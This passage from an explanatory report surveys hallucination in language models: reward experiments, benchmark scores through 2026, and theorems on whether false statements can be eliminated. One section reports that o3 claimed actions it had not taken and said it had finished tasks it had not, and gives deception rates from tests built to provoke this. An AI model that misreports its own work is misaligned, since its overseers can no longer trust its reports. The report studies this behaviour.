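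The team found part of the reason by examining the wrong answers. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone kept repeating the same flawed thought in 17.8% of its wrong SimpleQA answers, sometimes until it reached its length limit, compared with 5.6% for a model with both stages. To measure calibration, Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 in the model with both stages, but grew in the three models they tested with only one. They also claim that the one-stage models lost information about uncertainty from their internal states, but nine of the ten figures behind this claim are identical to the TriviaQA accuracies elsewhere in the paper, so the claim needs checking.

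None of these comparisons isolates the cause, because the models also differ in size and training data. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they trained none of the models themselves. In Li and Ng's comparison of twelve models, four of the six pairs involve distilled models, which learned by imitating R1 rather than from an outcome reward. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was an exception in their results, as it was more truthful than the non-reasoning GPT-4o on all three tests (by 3.4, 7.6 and 2.9 points).

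### Training the same model with a different reward

The best evidence on the cause comes from experiments that vary only the reward. Li and Ng trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions with matching passages from Wikipedia. A checking program compared each sentence of the model's reasoning with the passages. The algorithm then discouraged false sentences and encouraged true ones, whether or not the final answer was right. The model's score rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 35.7% to 75.5% on a set of mathematics problems. It did better on both tests than a version trained on the same data with a reward for the final answer only.

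Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried a similar approach on long answers with Llama-3.1-8B. When they rewarded only the share of claims supported by a web search, that share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judging model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail raised the supported share to 74.5% but made the answers even less useful, because the model padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model called him an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. The team's main version combines the reward for supported claims with a reward for answers that beat the original model's. Its supported share was 68.1%, with 23% more correct facts per answer, and it won 54.4% of comparisons.

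Both experiments are evidence against the idea that reasoning or reinforcement learning inevitably makes a model less truthful, and they suggest that the choice of reward matters a great deal. But they used models far smaller than o3 and relied on automatic checkers. Chen and colleagues did not have people check their results, and they warn that training may have fitted the model to the checker's quirks.

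### Claims about actions that o3 had not taken

Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found a different kind of hallucination in o3. Slashdot reports that the model claimed to have taken steps it had not, such as running code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT", though it had no such laptop. This kind of falsehood is harder for a user to catch than a wrong date of birth, because no public source records what a model did during a conversation. It also matters more for agents. If an agent falsely reports that it has run the tests, the person supervising it may have no reason to look for the error.

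OpenAI later confirmed that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had finished tasks when it had not. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes tests designed to provoke this. In one, researchers asked o3 about images they had removed, and it gave deceptive responses 87% of the time. It did so in 61% of cases when its browsing tool was broken, and in 47% of coding tasks with an obstacle it could not overcome. Rewards based on outcomes may encourage such behaviour if the grader receives a confident report of success and cannot check whether the work was done.

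### What GPT-5 changed

In August 2025, less than four months after o3, OpenAI released GPT-5. During training, OpenAI had put its reasoning version in situations where the task was partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Deceptive responses fell to 9% with missing images, 11% with broken tools and 17% in coding. The company also used a monitoring program to read the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations typical of real use. The program flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. (About a fifth of the responses it flags are false alarms.)

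Factual errors fell too. OpenAI's April table contained only reasoning models, so it could not show whether they hallucinate more than other models. The table below therefore includes GPT-4o. The figures for long answers come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, and those for typical ChatGPT use come from its *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

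| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, no web access | Hallucination rate, as above | 52% | 46% | 40% |
| Long answers about concepts, no web access | False claims | 0.9% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Long answers about objects, no web access | False claims | 1.1% | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| Biographies, no web access | False claims | 5.6% | 24.2% | 3.7% |
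| Typical ChatGPT requests, with web access | False claims | 12.9% | 12.7% | 4.5% |

Compared with GPT-4o, o3 gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA but made four to seven times as many false claims in long answers written from memory. On typical requests with web access, the two models were about equally accurate. OpenAI emphasised that GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 in long answers, but on questions about concepts and objects this only returned it to about GPT-4o's level. On typical requests, GPT-5 improved on both earlier models. The share of responses with at least one major error fell from 22.0% for o3 to 4.8% for GPT-5, which still made nearly as many correct claims per response. OpenAI's own models graded the long answers, and the grader for typical requests agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims.

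OpenAI's April table is good evidence that a more capable model can give more false answers than its predecessor. It is weak evidence about reasoning models as a class, whose hallucination rates on PersonQA range from about 15% to 48% in that table and the o3-mini result alone. Other laboratories use different training and get different results. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* lists rates of 2.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% for xAI's Grok 4, both reasoning models, on a test of summarising documents. Reported rates can also change for a single model. OpenAI gave o3 a SimpleQA hallucination rate of 51% in April and 46% in August, a difference almost as large as the gap between o1 and o3 in the April table. The company notes that its comparison figures come from the latest version of each model. The hallucination section of GPT-5's system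 card has no PersonQA result, so it does not show whether the 33% rate that had drawn attention to o3 came down.

The small models provide the clearest sign that training can reduce hallucination without adding knowledge. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong in the August figures. Its successor, the small reasoning version of GPT-5, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and left about 52% unanswered. Per 100 questions, it gave 51 fewer answers than o4-mini, with 49 fewer wrong and only 2 fewer right. If o4-mini had withheld 51 answers at random, it would have lost about 12 right ones. The drawback is that users get no answer to about half of these very hard questions.

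## Hallucination scores from late 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 suggest that a developer can cut false answers sharply, but OpenAI was testing its own models. In November 2025, an outside company that compares AI models, Artificial Analysis, released a benchmark of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Over the next year, the share of questions that leading models answered wrongly fell by more than half at OpenAI and by even more at Google. It fell less at Anthropic, whose most accurate model on the test, Claude Fable 5.1, guesses more often than its predecessor.

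### How AA-Omniscience works

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A language-model agent writes the questions from reliable sources, and people only review them (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The questions are deliberately difficult, as on SimpleQA. Each model answers every question once, from memory, without web search or other tools. A second model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

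The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports accuracy, a net score and a hallucination rate. The net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate divides wrong answers by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. If a is accuracy and w is the wrong-answer share, then

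net score = a − w

hallucination rate = w / (1 − a)

Any two of these figures determine the others. Claude Opus 4.1, which led the first results, had a net score of 4.8 and a hallucination rate of 48%, so it must have answered about 36% of the questions correctly and 31% incorrectly.

This rate doesn't depend on how often a model answers correctly, so a very weak model can score well. On a later version of the board, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost every question.

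Larger models can look worse than they are for the same reason. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the lowest hallucination rate, which the announcement gives as both 26% and 28%. Haiku gave more wrong answers than right ones, so it must have answered between 21% and 28% of all questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 73% in September 2026, but it answered 24% of questions wrongly, about the same as Haiku. Fable was far more likely to guess when it didn't know an answer, but there were far fewer answers it didn't know.

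This also affects Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that declined every question would get a third of the points available for AA-Omniscience.

### Scores on the original questions

When Artificial Analysis launched its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports. By spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the *AA-Omniscience* board with 33, and Claude Fable 5 reached 40 in June.

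The table below tracks three companies' scores on the original questions. Some figures are published, and the rest are calculated from the formulas above. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Gemini models are the least exact because they rely partly on reported differences between models.

| Developer | Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
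| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 39% | 3% | 92% | 19 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 19% | 19% | 51% | 43 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% | 13 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 50% | 33 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% | 43 |
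| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's models became even less likely to abstain when they couldn't answer correctly, but their share of wrong answers still fell from 49% to 39% because they could answer more questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra then halved that share. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the new model's accuracy also rose by four points, so it did not lower its hallucination rate by giving fewer correct answers.

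Astra left about 16 more questions per 100 without a full answer than Sol. If Sol had withheld 16 of its answers at random, about 10 of those would have been correct. Astra must therefore be fairly good at declining questions it would have got wrong, although some of the improvement comes from its greater knowledge.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a clearer case because its accuracy hardly changed. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. By the estimates in the table, that removed about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions without reducing the number of right ones. Gemini 3 Pro evidently had some usable information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong but answered anyway.

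This is more encouraging than the Princeton result on discrimination, in which most agents' stated confidence hardly helped to identify their failures. But the tasks differ, and a model may detect a missing fact, such as a date, more easily than an error somewhere in a long web search.

The scores do not show how Google and OpenAI achieved this fall. Either company could have changed its training data, its model's default instructions, or its training rewards, much as OpenAI did when it rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that a task was impossible. The fall was not a by-product of greater capability, since GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5 but had a higher hallucination rate. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that developers have to treat reliability as a separate goal. However, each company roughly halved its wrong answers from one model to the next, which counts against the expectation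 that progress will be slow.

Anthropic's hallucination rates, by contrast, rose. In November 2025 its models had the three lowest rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, was seven points more accurate than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when unsure, and its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. If its accuracy was near 60%, Opus 5 gave about seven more right answers and three more wrong ones per 100 questions than Opus 4.8, which many users would accept.

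Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5. Per 1,000 questions, it gave 18 more right answers than Fable 5 but also 18 more wrong ones, so its net score did not change.

Both Fable scores are for a product rather than a single model, because Anthropic's safety system routes some requests to an Opus model. In the June tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of tasks across its index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

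The most accurate model was Grok 4, from xAI, at launch and Fable 5.1 in September 2026. From the first to the second, the hallucination rate rose from 64% to 73%, while the wrong-answer share fell from 39% to 24%. Anyone who followed only the hallucination rate would have concluded that matters were getting worse.

### Changes of grader and questions

The table mixes results graded by different models. Artificial Analysis began with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, switched to Gemini 3 Flash in the first half of 2026, and switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August. One model may grade a vague answer as wrong where another would grade it as partial or close enough.

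Changing the grader may affect scores considerably. Fable 5 scored 40 at its June launch but 43 on a board that Artificial Analysis published after the release of Opus 5. On the same board, Opus 5 had an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which implies a hallucination rate of about 61%, up from 50% at its launch. If the settings were the same, a change of grader most likely explains both differences. The increase in Opus 5's hallucination rate is nearly as large as the one Artificial Analysis had reported between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

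Differences of a few points between models from different months therefore mean little. The comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is more reliable, because Artificial Analysis published the two rates side by side in September, and the 41-point fall is much larger than any change the graders seem to have caused.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis also changed the questions. Version 1.1 has 3,000, half as many as before. The company removed the questions that models had largely mastered and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and repaired others that were ambiguous or mistaken. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and that most models score lower on the new one even though they have not become worse. Fable 5.1's net score, however, rose from 43 to 46. Faulty questions may have lowered its earlier score, since a strong model is more likely to give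 the true answer and be marked wrong for it.

Artificial Analysis again published part of the new set so that developers can test their own models. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 at launch and differed by 0.2 points on average, so the public questions are a fair sample of the whole set. But developers had not yet had time to train on the public questions, and the scores could diverge later.

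### The ranking by wrong answers

Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* board with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are not in the top three on any of these measures, perhaps because Artificial Analysis had not yet tested them.

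The next table converts the results into wrong-answer shares. GPT-6 Astra's figures come from the original questions, so its position is approximate.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 70% | 22% | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 62% | 51% | 19% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |

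Ranking the four models by fewest wrong answers exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy. Fable 5.1 and Astra are almost 20 points apart on hallucination rate, but only three points apart on wrong answers after the conversion. The change of questions could easily account for that three-point gap, but the gap between those two models and the Gemini models is far too large for it to explain.

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 answers more questions and makes more errors. Out of 100 hard questions, it answers about 90 and gets 22 wrong, while Argon answers about half and gets two wrong. Argon's answers are therefore correct about 96% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1, but Argon users have to look elsewhere for about half their questions.

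The net score counts a wrong answer as being as harmful as a right answer is useful. If a wrong answer instead does c times as much harm, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22c points per 100 questions, Carbon 59 − 5c and Argon 48 − 2c. Carbon scores highest when c is between about 0.5 and 4. Fable 5.1 scores highest when c is lower, as it might be for someone collecting ideas to check later. Argon scores highest when c is higher, which is plausible for drug doses or filing deadlines.

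Carbon's result is the strongest evidence in this record against the idea that knowledgeable models inevitably guess when they don't know the answer. Carbon answered 59% of the new questions correctly and gave about an eighth as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5, which answered 57% of the old questions correctly. The exact ratio is unreliable because the question sets differ, but the new set was harder for most models.

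### Tests that rank the models differently

All of these scores come from questions that models answer from memory. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, instead gives models a document and checks their summaries for claims that the document does not support. In the 2025 figures that TechRadar published, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower hallucination rate than Grok 4, and both were below 5%. The order was reversed on AA-Omniscience, where Grok 4's rate was 64% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was roughly 80%, more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. How often a model guesses about obscure facts is a poor guide to whether it will stick to the text of a document it is summarising.

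Tests with similar questions give closer results. OpenAI reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 40% on SimpleQA, apparently as a share of all questions. That is not far from the model's 49% wrong-answer share on AA-Omniscience. SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection of the SimpleQA questions, is a similar test. FACTS, a set of tests from Google, also covers answers that a model must base on documents or search results, and HalluHard uses conversations in which the model can search the web. In those settings a model can cite a real page for something the page does not contain, an error that cannot occur on AA-Omniscience.

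Models remain unreliable even when they are given the relevant documents. On GDP.pdf, which asks for detailed answers based on long professional documents, GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%. An answer can fail by leaving something out, so the failure rates are not hallucination rates. Still, Astra gave half as many wrong answers from memory as Sol but was only slightly more likely to meet every criterion on this test.

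OpenAI's models score far better on the company's own hallucination test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The first copies gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that day the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening OpenAI had restored the original ones. The company told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the tools around it and the particular run, but a variation of that size is as large as Astra's 4.2% rate itself.

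Both versions of the post show a fall of about two thirds or more, so the results on OpenAI's test and AA-Omniscience at least moved in the same direction. Outsiders can't say much about why the levels are so far apart. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of questions.

### Comparison with progress in mathematics

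FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI, is a natural measure of peak capability over a similar period. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. The share of problems the best model failed to solve fell from about 95% to 2.4%, roughly fortyfold, in 14 months.

On these figures, peak capability in mathematics improved faster than any measure of factual reliability in AA-Omniscience. The highest accuracy rose from 39% at launch to 68% on the latest board, so the share of questions that the most accurate model failed to answer correctly fell by only about half, from 61% to 32%. OpenAI's wrong-answer share fell by a factor of about 2.5 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Google's fell about ninefold from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, though the questions changed between those two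 results.

It is impossible to say how much faster, because neither comparison uses a fixed test throughout. Epoch AI revised its problems, and Artificial Analysis halved its question set and renewed part of what was left. Artificial Analysis also discards questions once most models can answer them, which keeps error rates high even as models learn more. The choice of model matters even more. On the latest leaderboard, the wrong-answer share is 22% for the most accurate model and 2% for the most cautious, and either could be presented as the state of the art.

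The mathematics scores are less solid than a figure like 97.6% suggests. Forlini compared copies of the launch post and found that the score listed for Claude Fable 5.1 changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while Astra's stayed the same. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort level, which is suitable for measuring peak capability but isn't what a typical user gets. Scores can also depend heavily on settings. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set.

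The two tests also reward different things. FrontierMath gives zero for a wrong answer, the same as for no answer. A model can often solve a FrontierMath problem by working longer and testing several approaches. Reasoning cannot recover an obscure fact that was never learned, so without a search tool the best the model can do is decline to answer. Some of the difference in pace therefore probably comes from the difference between reasoning and recall, and would remain even if developers worked equally hard on both.

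## Proofs about whether hallucination can be eliminated

On the newest version of AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon gives wrong answers to only about 2% of questions. Whether that figure could reach zero is partly a mathematical question. Several theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, a language model must produce some false statements. Their most general theorem applies to every possible computer program but gives no error rate. The theorems that give a rate apply to a model that has learned to predict text, a stage called pretraining, but has not yet had the further training that turns it into a chatbot.

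### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved the most general result in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Real-world truth is very hard to define formally, so they instead imagine a world in which every question has exactly one right answer, given by a function f that a computer could calculate. A model learns from as many examples of questions with their right answers as its developer wants to supply. By their definition, the model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

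Take any list of models that a computer program could write out one after another. According to the theorem, there is some f on which every model in the list hallucinates. One such list includes every model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, and the authors say that this covers all existing language models. The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

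1. Put the models in order, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and put all possible questions in order too.
2. Write down every model's answer to every question.
3. Define the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on.
4. Every model is then wrong on at least one question, the one with its own number.

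| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Right answer | no | no | yes |

If questions can have more than two possible answers, a small change to the proof gives every model infinitely many errors. The right answer to question n must now differ from the answers of models 1 to n, so model 1 is wrong on every question, model 2 is wrong from the second question onwards, and so on.

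The proof chooses the correct answers after listing the models, so that they contradict every model on the list. It therefore doesn't show that the truth about chemistry or law is a function of this kind. Because f is computable, some program answers every question about it correctly, but that program isn't on the list. Xu and colleagues have shown that no single training method can learn every possible truth, but a chatbot doesn't need to learn nearly that much. They also conclude that hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world, because their formal world is part of it. That does not follow for any particular set of questions. As a counterexample, OpenAI's researchers describe a program with a calculator and a database that answers a fixed set of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else.

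Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also write that their theorem does not cover a model that gets information from outside its training examples, such as from a database. This exception applies only when the model gets new information about the truth, for example from a database that people keep correcting. The theorem still covers a model with a calculator, because a calculator is a fixed program and the two together form a single program to which the diagonal argument applies.

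The argument is more relevant in practice to tasks that take too long. A model with limited time cannot list every string of 50 characters made from two letters, because there are about 10¹⁵ of them, but it could output a response stating that it can't complete the task.

### How much a model can answer without ever being wrong

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how many questions a program can answer if it may abstain but must never be wrong. One example is whether a mathematical statement follows from axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic. Some statements are provable, some are refutable (their negation is provable), and some are neither.

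Suppose a program always replies with yes, no or "I don't know", and that it answers yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one. Its yes answers would then give a computable rule for separating the provable statements from the refutable ones, but logicians have known since the 1950s that no such rule exists. A program that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a refutation. There must be infinitely many of these, because if there were finitely many, its programmer could store the missing answers and no such abstentions would remain.

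This limit doesn't apply if the program may run forever. It can then search for a proof and a refutation at the same time and reply when it finds either, although the user will wait forever if neither exists. The limit also doesn't apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can settle every statement. Imamura presents his result as a worst case and says it does not estimate hallucination rates. The infinitely many statements on which a program has to abstain might rarely come up.

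### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* about the diagonal argument, which an online encyclopedia and a journalist had cited as a fundamental limit. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but it gives a wrong answer only about once in every million times it is asked.

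Their theorem holds for any truth, even one that no computer could calculate. Given enough correct examples of the questions users ask, rote learning can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes. The model stores every question and answer it has seen and returns an empty reply to anything else. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many questions up to any given length, so a large enough training set will contain almost all the questions people ask.

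Nobody could collect that much data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of just 20 characters. The paper shows that the training set must be huge unless one makes assumptions about the structure of language. It uses the memoriser only to argue that when a real chatbot hallucinates often, the cause is its data or its algorithm, and that the diagonal argument does not explain it. That seems right, but it leaves open how often a model with a realistic amount of data must fail.

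### Facts that appear only once

The memoriser fails on whatever its training data left out. Statisticians can estimate how much that is with the Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new as the share of past observations that occurred exactly once.

Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Ada's four times, Ben's three times, and Cleo's, Dev's and Eli's once each. Three of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so about 30% of future mentions should concern someone new. An eleventh mention would concern someone new only if it were unique among the eleven. If the mentions come in random order, the last is as likely to be unique as any other, so the chance that it concerns someone new equals the expected share of unique mentions among all eleven. The estimate uses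 the share of mentions (three of ten), not the share of people who appear only once (three of five, or 60%).

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to derive a minimum rate of hallucination. They make several assumptions in the model's favour: the training text contains no errors, the world doesn't change, and each document states at most one fact. The facts have to be arbitrary, such as where somebody ate lunch last Tuesday and what they had, so that nothing in the training text helps distinguish unseen true statements from false ones. False statements of this kind must also vastly outnumber true ones.

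The remaining assumption is that the model is calibrated, meaning that the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text with the same probability, on average. Pretraining pushes models toward this because it rewards accurate prediction of text. The Princeton group used calibration in a different sense when it compared agents' stated confidence with their success.

The conclusion then follows quickly. If 30% of the facts in new text are ones the model hasn't seen, a calibrated model has to devote about 30% of its output to statements it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that 30% is hallucination. In full, with a probability of at least 99%,

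hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. With a hundred million documents, the last term is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Kalai and Vempala also show that the minimum could not be much higher, because a nearly calibrated model can hallucinate at about this rate and no more.

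The theorem does not apply to facts that appear many times or to facts that follow from a rule, such as sums. The title of a published paper usually appears in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent one. The paper that proves the theorem suggests other causes for invented titles, such as limited model capacity. The theorem also does not apply to summaries of a document, where a program could check each claim against the source. It therefore does not make Claude's false finding about poetry and memory unavoidable.

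Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. Training after pretraining can reduce hallucination by making the model less calibrated in their sense. They reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in a controlled setting in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They hoped to treat the minimum as an equation and measure how much each term contributes, but the figures varied widely with model type, model size and the data, so they rely only on the general pattern. The share of facts seen once is better evidence of where a pretrained model will hallucinate than of exactly how often.

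### Generating true statements and recognising them

Kalai and Vempala's model had no questions in it and no way to say "I don't know". Three years later Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published a more general theorem that includes both. It links producing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. A pretrained model can take this test if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of possible falsehoods. Then

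error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid statements / F) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own output and real text exceed the 1/F threshold. Pretraining should keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better simply by raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold.

The factor of two comes from the two kinds of mistake on the test:

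- The model accepts a falsehood. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2F) of the test, but the model accepts it only if it generates it with a probability above 1/F, which is at least twice as much.
- The model rejects a true statement. Real text then contains statements that the model considers improbable, and a calibrated model must spend about the same share of its output on improbable statements. Few of these can be true, since there are few true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/F. The rest of that share goes to falsehoods.

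The paper's main example is a body of training text in which 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 200 of the next 1,000 birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. On a test with 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, about 400 would concern such people, and the model can do no better than chance on those. It would therefore make about 200 mistakes in 2,000, or 10%, and doubling that rate gives a 20% error rate when the model generates answers.

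The exact theorem subtracts a few terms. For a perfectly calibrated model, it gives a minimum error rate of about 18% if the training text contains a hundred million birthday facts. With only a million, the minimum is under 8% because the Good–Turing estimate is less certain. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a calibrated model that remembers every birthday in its training text and picks a random date for the others. With a hundred million facts, this model's error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so the true minimum is close to 20%.

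Kalai and colleagues show that including many examples of people saying "I don't know" in the training text is not enough to stop a model from guessing. A calibrated model learns how often people admit they don't know a birthday, but which birthdays those people didn't know is unrelated to which ones the model has learned. The model therefore produces "I don't know" at the right rate, but often for the wrong people.

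In the same example, suppose a developer trains the model to abstain on every birthday it has not seen. It would answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and none incorrectly. Guessing on the other 200 would add, on average, about half a right answer and more than 199 wrong ones. The abstaining model is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, because real text would have given a date. It could still be perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. So a model can give accurate confidence estimates without hallucinating.

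The theorem also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. An old-fashioned model that uses only the previous two words to predict the next one has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so it gets at least half of such sentences wrong. OpenAI reports that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered either 2 or 3 each time, while the reasoning model R1 could count letters reliably. A better model removes these errors, but not errors about birthdays missing from the training data.

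### The trade-off between validity and breadth

A separate line of research, dating back to 1960s work on language learning, examines what a model can learn from examples given unlimited time. A language here is any infinite set of valid strings. The model sees more and more strings from an unknown language, which belongs to a known list of candidates, and has to produce new strings from that language. The valid strings can stand for true statements and all other strings for hallucinations.

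Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that there is an algorithm that, after finitely many examples from an unknown language, always reaches a point where it produces only new, valid strings, although it may never work out which language it is seeing. Their algorithm does this by restricting itself to a narrow part of the language, so they asked whether a model could produce only valid strings and still cover the whole language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved that for most lists of candidate languages, no model in a large class, which includes models that predict the next word, can do both. A model that did both would in effect have identified the language, which earlier theorists had shown is usually impossible.

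For example, suppose the candidate languages are "all whole numbers", "all whole numbers from −1 up", "all from −2 up", and so on, and the smallest number a model has seen is −7. Numbers from −7 up are valid under every remaining candidate, but −8 could be wrong, because the true language could be "all from −7 up". If the true language is all whole numbers, a model that always avoids this risk will always leave out infinitely many valid numbers.

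Kalavasis and colleagues also found that a model can achieve both validity and breadth for any countable list of candidates if it is shown invalid strings, labeled as such, as well as valid ones. In the example, learning that −8 is invalid would settle the question. They suggest that human feedback after pretraining may work in a similar way, because it shows the model what not to say.

Under these results, a model fails if it could produce any invalid string, even with a probability of one in a trillion. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) relaxes this standard by allowing some errors. It shows that for every combination of hallucination rate and breadth, there is a set of languages for which a model can achieve that combination but nothing stricter. In this theory, the minimum hallucination rate therefore depends on what the model has to learn. It is still an open question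 when a higher hallucination rate would allow more breadth.

### An impossibility theorem about confidence

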